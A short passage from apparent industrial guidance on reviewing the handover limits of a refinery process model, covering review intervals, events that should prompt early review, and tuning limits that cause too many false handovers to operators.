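The intervals are a matter of judgement, and a refinery that changes its crude oil every three days would need shorter ones. Some events should bring the review forward, such as retraining, a harmful error, a failed handover or the departure of the engineer who owns the entry.

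Reviewers should also look for limits that are too tight. If the vessel's model hands over 40 times in a month and operators find nothing wrong in 38 cases, they will soon stop taking the handovers seriously. The engineer could widen the limit that causes most of the handovers, if the calculation behind it allows, or repair the noisy thermometer that keeps triggering it.
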